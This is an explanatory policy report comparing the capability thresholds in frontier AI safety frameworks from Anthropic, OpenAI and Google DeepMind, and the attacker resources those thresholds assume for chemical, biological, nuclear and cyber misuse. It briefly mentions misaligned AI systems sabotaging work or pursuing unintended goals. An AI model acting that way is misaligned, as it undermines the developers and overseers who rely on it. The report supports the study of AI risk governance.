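# What Resources Frontier Safety Frameworks Assume in Their Misuse and Autonomy Thresholds

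## What is a capability threshold, and what resources can it assume?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer describes which abilities would make its most advanced models dangerous, how it tests for them, and what protections it will put in place once a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, covers twelve developers. They include Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini.

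All three companies' frameworks center on capability thresholds, which are described levels of model ability at which the developer calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for instance, has one for a model that would help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons. A model's ability leads to harm only if someone has the resources to use it, such as a laboratory or the money to rent one, a few free months, or enough computing power to run the model thousands of times. Every threshold rests on some assumption about these resources, and the developers differ in how openly they state it.

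### The three documents

Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that create new risks of severe harm, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a set of protocols with a similar purpose. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in under three years, while OpenAI has published two versions of its framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and version 2.

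| Framework | First version | Versions in between | Latest version | Names for its thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0, 19 September 2023 | 2.0 (October 2024), 2.1 (March 2025), 2.2 (May 2025), 3.0 (February 2026), 3.1 and 3.2 (April 2026), 3.3 (May 2026) | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Capability or usage thresholds |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta, 18 December 2023 | None | 2, 15 April 2025 | High, Critical |
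| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0, 17 May 2024 | 2.0 (February 2025), 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Critical Capability Levels, Tracked Capability Levels |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework will probably change soonest. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds in it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes practices OpenAI has since added, such as a safety review at each step from research to internal use to public release. OpenAI maintains a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union.

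### If-then commitments

The frameworks consist largely of conditional promises. If tests indicate that a model has reached a threshold, the developer applies certain protections before taking the next step. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarises OpenAI's version, which is the simplest. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

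Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" a little below each Critical Capability Level, so that a model does not pass the level unnoticed between rounds of tests. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually combines security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone who copies them run it) with measures on its use, such as monitoring and account bans. Since April 2026 the company has also had Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe, which receive proportionately lighter treatment.

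Anthropic has loosened its commitments about what happens when a model crosses a threshold. It used to commit not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Since version 3.0, it has listed what it plans to do at each threshold and, in a separate column, what the whole industry ought to do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry column alone because of a collective action problem, in which the least careful developer would set the pace if a careful one paused. The other two companies can also relax their commitments. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind treats the existence of similar, weakly protected models elsewhere as a sign that its own release adds little risk.

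It can also be unclear whether the "if" has been met. In August 2026 OpenAI had not concluded that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, but it could not rule this out. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company nonetheless tightened its security and paused any work with Astra that fell short of the new requirements. Anthropic relied even less on direct observation in November, when it declared its threshold for automated AI research met because of what it expected from future models, in a filing quoted by Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Five days before that filing, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had called it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July were already past the company's early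 warning threshold.

Google DeepMind deems a model's risk acceptable for further development and release if the model reaches none of the levels, because it should then lack the abilities needed to cause severe harm. A finding that "the model cannot do X" can thus allow a release to go ahead without the extra protections. This makes an incomplete finding a practical problem as well as a matter of wording.

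### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse means a person causes harm with the model. Google DeepMind defines it as threat actors using the critical capabilities of "deployed or exfiltrated models", which covers both thieves who copy the weights and customers who pay for access. Misalignment means the model causes harm unasked, because it pursues something its developer did not intend. OpenAI has separate appendices for safeguards against malicious users and safeguards against a misaligned model. It also describes its thresholds as things an AI system might "help someone do" or "do on its own".

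Those two pairs of terms do not quite match. "On its own" describes who does the work, whereas misalignment depends on whether anyone wanted it done. Someone who tells a model to break into a bank's computers has misused it, even if the model carries out every step alone. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems covers sabotage by an AI system that was directed towards it "either deliberately or inadvertently", which appears to include direction by a human saboteur as well as a training accident.

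### The form that thresholds share

Leave out the subject matter, and the thresholds have roughly the same shape. A model, in the hands of an actor with certain resources, raises the risk of some harm above what it would be with a baseline of other tools. (In a misalignment threshold the actor is the model itself.) The size of the rise is the uplift: how much more the actor can do with the model than without it. In symbols,

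uplift = E[harm | actor, resources, model] − E[harm | actor, resources, baseline],

where E[harm] is expected harm, the severity of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and then added up. The actor and the resources have to be the same on both sides of the minus sign. Otherwise the difference mixes the effect of the model with the effect of having more money.

None of the three companies writes its misuse thresholds as an equation, and they usually use a word like "significantly" or "meaningful" where a number might go. Google DeepMind comes closest to an equation with the phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale", but it attaches no figure to "severe". OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In its legal document, OpenAI includes risks from single incidents with more than 50 deaths or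 $1 billion of losses. The same model, used by the same actor, could plausibly matter under one of these definitions and not the other.

The baseline is the set of tools that the developer assumes the actor would have without the new model. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI uses unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. For its novel weapons threshold, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Good chatbots existed by then, so this baseline is stronger, and the same new model will show somewhat less uplift against it.

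All three baselines stay fixed as AI improves, which lets them capture increases in capability that accumulate over many releases. If a developer compared each model only with the previous one, each might add too little to cross the threshold, yet after ten releases the public would have a tool that would have caused alarm had it arrived all at once. Google DeepMind does use a moving baseline at a later step, when it considers what other public models can already do in deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether releasing it makes things worse are therefore judged against different baselines, so a model can cross the threshold even if its release adds little risk.

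OpenAI also considers resources earlier, when it decides which dangers need thresholds. One of its five criteria is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that it could not be caused with existing tools "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". A harm that a government could already cause for a billion dollars may count as net new if a model would let a small group cause it for a few thousand.

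### Which resources, and from whom

At least eight resources can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. A person needs skill to follow a model's advice and notice its mistakes. Money buys materials, helpers and more use of the model, and equipment means physical things such as laboratory instruments. Computing power limits how long a model can reason about a problem and how many copies can run at once. Tools are the software a model uses to search, run code or operate other programs, while access covers the accounts, networks and files within reach. Time also matters, as does the number of attempts, which is easier to overlook. Someone who can fail four hundred times without penalty has a much better chance of succeeding than someone who gets one try.

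These resources can come from three sources. User-supplied resources are what the person using the model brings, such as training, savings or a workshop. Developer-supplied resources come from the company that runs the model, for example when the company lets the model work on internal code or use a large share of the company's computers. Self-acquired resources are those the AI system obtains for itself, say by earning money online or taking over somebody else's machines.

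Computing power is one resource whose supplier depends on the scenario. An ordinary customer pays a small fee to run the model in the developer's data centre. A thief who steals the weights must find the chips, but can remove the safeguards. A company that sets its own model to work on AI research may provide more computing power than any customer could afford, and a model that had escaped onto the internet would have to buy or steal its own.

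The supplier matters because it determines which protections work. Blocking a suspicious account can hinder a malicious customer, but not a model working inside the company that made it. Google DeepMind's rules reflect this difference. For misuse, the company requires protections on the model's use only when it releases the model outside Google. For AI research and misalignment, it also requires them for high-risk uses by its own employees, such as building internal security systems.

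### Stated, implied or silent

An assumption about resources is *stated* when the developer puts it into words. In a footnote to its threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. An assumption is *implied* when the developer does not name the resource but the threshold makes little sense without it. OpenAI does not mention a laboratory in its High threshold for biology, but creating a biological weapon requires somewhere to work.

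The text is *silent* when it fits several assumptions that would lead to different verdicts. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. The same High threshold concerns a model that enables "novice" actors to make known weapons, and the post points out that this could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them, a ten-thousandfold difference. The threshold is also silent on how many attempts a novice gets. Deciding whether a text implies an assumption or is silent on it takes judgment, and careful readers will sometimes disagree.

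### One model, several verdicts

A hypothetical, harmless example shows how meeting a threshold depends on resources. An amateur weather watcher who has never learned to code wants a program that can read the data stored in her discontinued weather station. Suppose that a model writes a working program in 5% of attempts, that each attempt costs $2, and that she would have no chance of succeeding without help. The threshold is met if the model raises her chance of success by at least 50 percentage points over a baseline without generative AI.

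With $10 she can make five attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, and the model is below the threshold. With $100 she can make fifty attempts, the chance rises to about 92%, and the same model is far above the threshold. It crosses the threshold when her budget reaches $28, which is enough for fourteen attempts.

A bigger budget can also move a model back below the threshold. Money increases what an actor can do without the model as well as with it, so it has to be counted in both estimates. Suppose she has $1,500, and a specialist would do the job for that sum with a 95% chance of success. Her baseline is now 95%, so the model can add at most five percentage points and falls below the threshold again.

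How much the budget helps also depends on her other resources. The calculations above assume that she can tell a working program from a broken one by comparing its output with the station's display. If the display is dead and she lacks the skill to check any other way, she has to pick one of her fifty programs at random, and her chance of success falls back to 5%. If the station's memory can survive only five attempts to read it, $100 gives her no better chance than $10.

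So the claim "The model cannot read the weather station" is usually true of one attempt, false of fifty, and irrelevant to someone who can hire a specialist. The findings that developers rely on also depend on the resources assumed. Google DeepMind acknowledges that others may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it does in testing, and it tries to allow for this by adding computing power and supporting software to its tests. OpenAI treats a single round of capability tests as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. A model's failure on a test is good evidence about what an actor with the tester's tools, budget and patience could do with it, but weaker evidence about anyone who has more.

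## What resources do the chemical and biological thresholds give the attacker?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for models that help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI each set a lower threshold for attackers with little training and a higher one for more expert attackers. Google DeepMind describes the attacker in the same words at both of its levels. The frameworks cover skill better than any other resource. They hardly mention the laboratory equipment and materials needed to make a weapon.

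### Attackers with basic training

Anthropic's first threshold concerns AI systems that can "significantly help" individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The threshold specifies the attacker's skill, and Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. This is broad enough to include a civil engineer who has never worked in a laboratory as well as a biologist.

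The current wording does not specify how much money or time the attacker has. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy assumed that attackers had funding and up to a year to invest, but no specialised expertise at the start. It compared what they could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic removed that passage when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0. Under the present threshold, a reader cannot tell whether the graduate has a weekend and $500 or a year and $500,000. The only remaining hint is in Anthropic's advice to the industry, which refers to individual users and "relatively small teams".

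OpenAI's High threshold covers a model whose assistance enables "novice" actors to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the word "relevant" probably excludes the civil engineer. OpenAI's threshold also stops at creating the weapon, whereas Anthropic's includes deploying it. Both differences mean that a model needs to provide less help to reach OpenAI's threshold. But to "enable" someone takes more than to "significantly help" them, so it is hard to say which threshold a given model would reach first.

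OpenAI describes the associated risk as terror attacks by non-state actors, which rules out a government's resources. OpenAI does not mention money. It implies that the attacker needs a workplace, and its legal document supports this reading. One example of this level in that document is help that "enables accurate and successful troubleshooting". People can only troubleshoot an experiment they are running, so the novice in this example must have somewhere to work, some supplies and more than one attempt.

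Skill also determines how much of a model's advice a person can safely use. Chemistry specialists tested Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model. Anthropic reports that they found it good at pulling together the scientific literature, which would save an attacker time, but found its answers occasionally sloppy in ways that would lead to failure. A novice would be more likely to act on mistakes that an experienced chemist might catch.

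### A team without a specialist, and a specialist without a team

The attacker in Anthropic's second threshold is a "well-resourced team", for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top-tier programmes. Anthropic therefore states the money and most of the skill, at least by example, and implies the equipment and materials, since a team with that budget could buy or rent a laboratory. The team lacks one of the world's leading specialists, of whom Anthropic suggests there may be hundreds. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace that specialist, so that the team could take a new weapon from design to use. The weapon must be capable of consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

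The threshold therefore depends on whether a model can fill the specialist's place. Halving the team's costs or saving it a year would not be enough. Anthropic justifies this by saying that scarce expertise is "currently the primary barrier" to such weapons. If practical technique or supplies are just as scarce, a model could make an attack considerably more likely while staying below the threshold.

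A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold in two ways. The first is to "enable an expert" to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to a new agent in the class that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention considers most dangerous. OpenAI does not say how skilled the expert is, or whether the expert has colleagues or money.

Anthropic therefore assumes an attacker who has a team and a budget but needs the model for top expertise, while OpenAI assumes one who already has expertise and needs the model for whatever else is missing. A model that gave useful ideas to a leading virologist but could not guide a group of recent graduates could meet OpenAI's condition and miss Anthropic's. A model good enough to replace the virologist would probably meet both, because an expert could also use it.

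OpenAI's second alternative involves no human expert. The model "can be connected to tools and equipment" and completes the whole process of making a biological threat "without human intervention". In the framework, OpenAI does not specify who obtains the materials or who owns the equipment, which could be the user's own robotic laboratory, a commercial laboratory that takes orders online, or a test facility at OpenAI. In the legal document, OpenAI's example is a model that "autonomously executes full design-acquisition-production-deployment pipeline", which would make the model responsible for obtaining supplies.

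Whether a model meets this condition depends on laboratories as well as on the model. If technicians still have to carry samples between machines, no model can finish the process alone. Once a laboratory automates that step, the same model might be able to. An assessment from 2025 could therefore go out of date even if OpenAI has not changed the model.

Some attackers fall between the levels, such as a single scientist with a doctorate and $50,000, who is neither a novice nor a well-resourced team. OpenAI's legal document places a model that "lowers barriers to experts" in the lowest of its three tiers, so helping this scientist make a known weapon faster would apparently not be enough for a model to reach High. Anthropic is more inclined to count such help. One of its stated reasons for applying its first threshold's safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 was that the model might save even experts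 substantial time.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on LessWrong, proposes intermediate warning levels based on which bottlenecks a model removes. Better-resourced attackers may already be using leading models. In the New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed Anthropic's report on misuse before publication, says he saw examples in it of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" doing so.

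### Google DeepMind's single attacker

Google DeepMind's critical level covers a model that gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift in "reference scenarios" that results in additional expected harm at severe scale. Its tracked level has the same actors and scenarios but a lower threshold for harm. Google DeepMind separates its levels by the severity of the harm, while Anthropic and OpenAI separate theirs mainly by who the attacker is and whether the weapon is new.

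"Resourced" presumably refers to money and may also cover staff, training and equipment, but the framework doesn't define the word or give any figures. The reference scenarios are probably detailed accounts of particular attacks, including the means each attacker has. If so, they may settle many of these questions inside the company, but the framework doesn't describe any of them. Outside readers therefore don't get most of the details that Anthropic gives in its footnotes.

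The security level that Google DeepMind attaches to the critical level suggests what resources it assumes attackers have. The company reasons that the actors who would gain most are unlikely to pose a serious threat of stealing the model's weights, judged against a category of attacker that the research organisation RAND calls OC3. This implies that the attackers use the model as customers or find a leaked copy, and cannot call on first-rate hackers.

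Google DeepMind's wording could cover the widest range of people. "Low" might include someone with no technical training, and "medium" might include a small funded team. As with OpenAI's novices, the framework does not specify how many of these people a model has to help. The answer could decide whether a model reaches the threshold, because it might greatly help a trained chemist but barely help a beginner.

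### How Anthropic's second attacker changed

Anthropic has described the attacker in its higher threshold in three ways since March 2025.

| Version | Attacker | What the model must do | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Substantially uplift their ability to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Not stated |
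| 3.0, February 2026 | Threat actors, for example moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Significantly help them create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |
| 3.3, May 2026 | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Functionally substitute for scarce, world-leading expertise, from design to deployment | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

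The attacker of 2026 may well be poorer than the attacker of 2025, even though "well-resourced" sounds richer than "moderately resourced", because a national weapons programme with only a few million dollars would be very small. The assumed skill has changed less. Version 2.1 described a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists, and the model would raise that team's abilities to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed programme.

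What counts as help has changed more. Anthropic's version 2.1 listed "substantially accelerating existing processes" as one way to cross the threshold, and under version 3.0 any significant help could count. Under version 3.3, speed and savings count only if the model can also replace the specialist.

Anthropic wrote in its changelog that it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the report on tests and safeguards released with the model), it called the change a clarification of what it had always meant. It added that its past arguments for why a model did not cross the old threshold would also work for the new one. That would be true of any new threshold that is harder to cross than the old one. To show that the two are equivalent, Anthropic would also have to argue that any model below the new threshold is below the old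 one.

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, says the new threshold is "strictly harder" to pass and that the change weakens the policy. He argues that the lack of a world-class virologist is one of many barriers, which together act as a layered defence. He presumes a well-funded state would have a chance with second-tier virologists. He also doubts that a model must help from end to end to be dangerous, though he can see why someone might take Anthropic's position. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, another post on LessWrong, also describes the change as making the threshold harder to pass.

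"Strictly harder" is slightly too strong, because the damage requirement became easier to meet. Version 3.0 required damage far beyond that of COVID-19, while version 3.3 requires only comparable damage. But the critics are right that the requirement for the kind of help is harder to meet, and this change may already have affected a verdict. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the second threshold, although it thought that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to the wording of version 3.0. Whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the earlier threshold depends on whether the weapons in question could do far more damage than COVID-19.

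Anthropic called this judgment much less clear than those for previous models. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1, again "with some uncertainty". The practical effect may have been limited, since Anthropic added protections for Mythos 5 in response to both thresholds, according to the post on warning levels.

### What each baseline leaves in the attacker's hands

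The baseline is what the attacker has without the model. OpenAI's baseline includes the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind's includes everything except generative AI, and the one in Anthropic's example includes the best AI models of 2023.

Suppose, for example, that 100 science graduates attempt a harmless but difficult laboratory project, and 40 of them succeed with a new model's help.

| What the graduates use instead of the new model | Successes without it | Uplift in percentage points | Success rate multiplied by |
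|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 8 | 32 | 5 |
| Today's tools, without generative AI | 10 | 30 | 4 |
| Today's tools, with the best AI models of 2023 | 16 | 24 | 2.5 |

If "significant" help means at least tripling the success rate, the model crosses the threshold against the first two baselines but not the third. If it means adding 20 percentage points, the model crosses it against all three. None of the frameworks specifies which kind of measure to use.

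The baselines in the first two rows differ because tools other than AI also improve. OpenAI's baseline holds all tools at their 2021 level. Google DeepMind's baseline excludes generative AI but has no date, so it can rise as equipment gets cheaper and laboratory services improve. The 2021 baseline still includes some generative AI, since OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model much weaker than today's, in 2020.

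OpenAI's baseline gives the novice "unlimited access" to the tools of 2021, without the paywalls and licence fees a real novice might face. This makes the baseline stronger and the measured uplift somewhat smaller. The threshold does not specify whether the novice's access to the new model is also unlimited. If it were limited to a cheap subscription, the two sides of the comparison would assume different budgets.

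The frameworks also don't always make clear which thresholds a baseline applies to. Google DeepMind's baseline covers all its misuse levels. OpenAI includes a baseline in its High threshold but not in its Critical one. Anthropic attaches its 2023 example to the second threshold, although version 2.2 of its framework had a similar comparison in the first. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that the comparison was hard to make. Experimenters can stop participants from using a chatbot, but they can't easily recreate the internet of several years ago.

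### Nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to its Research Categories in 2025, so they have no High or Critical level. One reason is that building a nuclear weapon requires fissile material, specialised equipment and other things that a model's advice cannot supply. Another is that much of the necessary knowledge is classified and the law controls both information and equipment, so OpenAI says that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting.

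These reasons support different conclusions. If attackers cannot get fissile material with or without the model, both terms in the uplift formula are close to zero, and so is the difference between them, which is a reason to think the danger is small. Secrecy is only a reason to think OpenAI cannot measure the danger, whether that danger is small or large. Since OpenAI tracks only capabilities it can measure, secrecy alone could justify the move.

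The physical argument is strong for a novice and weaker for a government that lacks experts but already has the material or a way to get it. OpenAI appears to have such an attacker partly in mind, because its definition of the category includes helping someone to "significantly accelerate" work on a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected". The case for moving radiological weapons is weaker, because OpenAI does not explain what physical barriers stand in the way of a radiological attack. It calls their risks "related but distinct" and gives nuclear research priority because the harm would probably be much greater.

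OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about nuclear and radiological weapons, and it may strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government if a model shows the relevant abilities. Anthropic dropped both kinds of weapon from its thresholds in version 3.0. Google DeepMind still covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in a single level. That level assumes attackers with low to medium resources, who would struggle to overcome the physical barriers that OpenAI describes, so its nuclear part may have little practical effect.

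### What uplift trials give their participants

An uplift trial estimates the difference in the formula directly. One group works with the model, a control group works with the baseline tools, and graders compare the results.

In 2025 Anthropic ran trials of this kind to measure how much its models helped people plan how to acquire biological weapons. After these trials and other tests, the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave the uplift described in its lower threshold, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic released the model with stronger safeguards, a decision it later described as precautionary. The trials did not show that people with basic training could carry out an attack.

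Anthropic ran two more trials for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biological scenario. The wiki page *Claude Mythos Preview* reports that in the virology trial, the average number of critical failures was 11.6 for a control group with only the internet, 6.5 for a group with the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, and 4.3 for the group with Mythos Preview. The size of the improvement again depends on the baseline, since the Mythos Preview group averaged 63% fewer critical failures than the internet-only group but only 34% fewer than the Opus 4.6 group.

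An internet-only control group comes closest to Google DeepMind's baseline of no generative AI. Under Anthropic's example, the control group could have used the best models of 2023, and would probably have had fewer failures. The trial may therefore overstate uplift by Anthropic's standard, an error on the side of caution.

The second trial was less alarming. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's approach, reports that no participant produced a plan that expert graders considered both highly uplifted by the model and credibly executable. The requirement that a plan be credibly executable makes money, equipment and materials relevant again, since even an excellent plan fails it if nobody could obtain what the plan requires.

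Participants in these two trials worked on protocols and plans, so the results measure knowledge more than the ability to get supplies or handle them. The trials may overstate the danger, because a good protocol can fail when an unpractised person carries it out. They may also understate it, because someone with a real laboratory could report each failure to the model and try again. Anthropic acknowledges that real-world risk depends on hands-on laboratory knowledge and on bottlenecks in acquiring materials, both of which it finds hard to quantify. It is supporting longer studies of laboratory skills.

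Anthropic ran no uplift trial for Claude Opus 4.8 because it judged the model weaker overall than Mythos Preview. It relied on automated tests, including a biological sequence design task from Dyno Therapeutics. This task compares the model alone with people alone, so it measures the model's skill but not how much a team would gain from using it.

Dyno had given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, with a limit of two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and up to one million tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes), and it made eight attempts. It scored above the 90th percentile of the human participants at predicting how sequences would behave, but below the 75th percentile at designing new ones.

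Anthropic then gave the model 24 hours, two million tokens and eight reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview, and its performance improved. The result therefore depends on the resources the model is given, although the experiment can't separate the effects of these three because they all changed at once. A team with millions of dollars could afford far more than two million tokens.

The post on construct validity questions the decision to skip human trials. It points out that Opus 4.8 outscored Mythos Preview on two of the automated tests, so a finding about the stronger model may not fully carry over. Anthropic used human-run evaluations again for Mythos 5.1, but MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* found no newer automated test for the second threshold than the one introduced with Opus 4.8 in May.

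### Who supplies what

The table shows who supplies each resource under the current thresholds, and whether the text states this, implies it or is silent.

| Threshold | Skill | Money | Equipment | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | User has basic technical training, model adds to it (stated) | Silent; stated as the user's in version 2.2 | User (implied) | User (implied) |
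| Anthropic, novel weapons | User has recent PhDs, model replaces a leading specialist (stated) | User, for example millions of dollars (stated) | User (implied) | User (implied) |
| OpenAI, High | User has basic relevant training, model adds to it (stated) | Silent | User (implied) | User (implied) |
| OpenAI, Critical, with an expert | User is an expert, model adds to this (stated) | Silent | User (implied) | User (implied) |
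| OpenAI, Critical, without human intervention | Model (stated) | Silent | Available (stated), owner silent | Silent; model, according to an example in the legal document |
| Google DeepMind, critical and tracked levels | Silent, unless "resourced" includes skill | User, low to medium (implied), no amount given | User (implied) | User (implied) |

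## Who supplies the resources in the cyber thresholds?

None of the current cyber thresholds describes the attacker. OpenAI specifies what the model can do and how well protected its targets are, Google DeepMind specifies the scale of the harm, and Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. The attacker may be left out because a cyberattack takes little more than computers and the skill to use them, and a model can supply much of the skill. Making a biological weapon takes a laboratory, materials and hands-on skill, so a threshold for it has to assume that somebody has them.

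### OpenAI's wording, clause by clause

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", meaning systems with decent protection, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", presumably flaws useful in a real attack. OpenAI introduces these two routes with "including", so a model could apparently qualify in some other way.

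The bottleneck depends on who is attacking. A criminal gang may lack skilled hackers, whereas an intelligence agency may have plenty and want them to work faster. OpenAI doesn't specify whose bottlenecks it means. It may mean those of people who already carry out some attacks, since the threshold uses the word "scaling" and the associated risk is a greater volume of "existing cyberattacks". The threshold also lacks the 2021 baseline that OpenAI uses for biology, so "existing" bottlenecks could be those of 2025 or those on the day of the test.

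A model can reach the Critical threshold in two ways. The first involves zero-day exploits, which are working attacks that use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A "tool-augmented model" must be able to find such flaws "without human intervention" and, also without it, develop exploits "of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems".

"Tool-augmented" means that the model has tools, but doesn't specify which ones or who provides them. They could be free programs that anyone can download or a research environment that only OpenAI has. "Without human intervention" means that the expertise must come from the model. Somebody still has to start the model and pay for its computing power, and the text doesn't specify how much they can spend. A model that needed a month and $1 million for each exploit would fit the wording as well as one that needed an hour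 and $10.

The second way is to "devise and execute" new strategies for attacking hardened targets from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal". Here OpenAI does state that somebody supplies a goal. But an attacker needs accounts, servers and a connection to the target as well as an exploit, and OpenAI doesn't specify whether the person with the goal provides these or the model has to get them.

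OpenAI raises the difficulty in its biological thresholds partly by moving from a novice to an expert, and in its cyber thresholds by moving from "reasonably hardened" targets to "hardened" ones. Defining difficulty by the target makes sense for a task that the model does alone, but the standard for "hardened" can change. If defenders use AI to find and repair flaws, a system that counted as hardened in 2025 may look poorly protected in 2027, and an unchanged model could then fall below the threshold.

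OpenAI has also described the Critical threshold more loosely since writing the framework. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) restates both conditions but drops "tool-augmented". Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model Astra, mentions tools again in a summary for general readers, where Critical means that a model can do these things "with the right tools and access". The framework does not mention access. The summary also replaces "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step", which allows a person to guide some of the steps. OpenAI may not have intended any change, but a model could meet the summary's definition without meeting the framework's.

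### Google DeepMind's uplift level

Google DeepMind has one cyber level, for a model that gives enough uplift with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Unlike its level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which covers only attackers with low to medium resources, the cyber level sets no limit on the attackers' resources. There is also no tracked level below it.

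Leaving the attacker unspecified matters more here than in OpenAI's Critical threshold, because the size of the uplift depends on who is using the model. Suppose that in an authorized security exercise, a model raises the success rate of amateurs from 0% to 20%, of a small professional team from 30% to 60%, and of a state agency from 90% to 92%. If the threshold were an uplift of 25 percentage points, the model would cross it only for the professionals. The average uplift across the three groups is about 17 points, which is below the threshold. An evaluator therefore has to choose an attacker, or a mixture of attackers, to decide whether a model reaches the level. Google DeepMind may well do this in its internal scenarios, but the published level doesn't include the choice.

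In the security reasoning that accompanies this capability level, Google DeepMind does mention well-resourced state actors, who might want to steal such a model. It nonetheless recommends the same security level as for its weapons threshold. It reasons that automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage from a theft, so stronger security probably doesn't justify the harm to innovation.

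Google DeepMind used to have two cyber levels, one for autonomy and one for uplift. Judging by their names, the first covered attacks that a model carries out and the second covered attacks that it helps a person carry out. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) reports that the company assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro against both. The model reached neither level, but it did reach the alert threshold for uplift, and the company responded by testing more often and bringing its protections forward.

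Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework has only the uplift level. A model that carries out an entire attack on request presumably still counts, since its user has received about as much help as anyone could. The level fits less well when a model attacks someone without being asked, because nobody has received any uplift. Google DeepMind deals with misaligned models in a separate part of the framework.

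### Why Anthropic's table has no cyber row

The threshold table in Anthropic's current policy has two rows for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems and one for automated research, but none for cyber attacks. Version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, had no cyber threshold either, but it listed "Cyber Operations" as a capability that needed investigation. It described this capability as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", also without naming an attacker.

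Anthropic said at the time that it had not set a threshold because it did not yet know where the threshold should lie or what safeguards should go with it. It also said that stronger safeguards might be unnecessary by the time a model had the capability, for example because defenders could use the same abilities. In the meantime, it planned to consult experts, test its models before or after release, and consider giving different users different levels of access.

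Anthropic dropped the list when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0. In the current policy's changelog, Anthropic calls this a comprehensive rewrite and does not mention cyber operations. The nearest thing to an explanation in the policy is a general remark that Anthropic wants to keep it focused on "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most" and to meet its legal duties in separate documents. One of those documents, published to comply with a California law, is the Frontier Compliance Framework, in which Anthropic explains how it uses tiers of capability to assess cyber offence and other threats.

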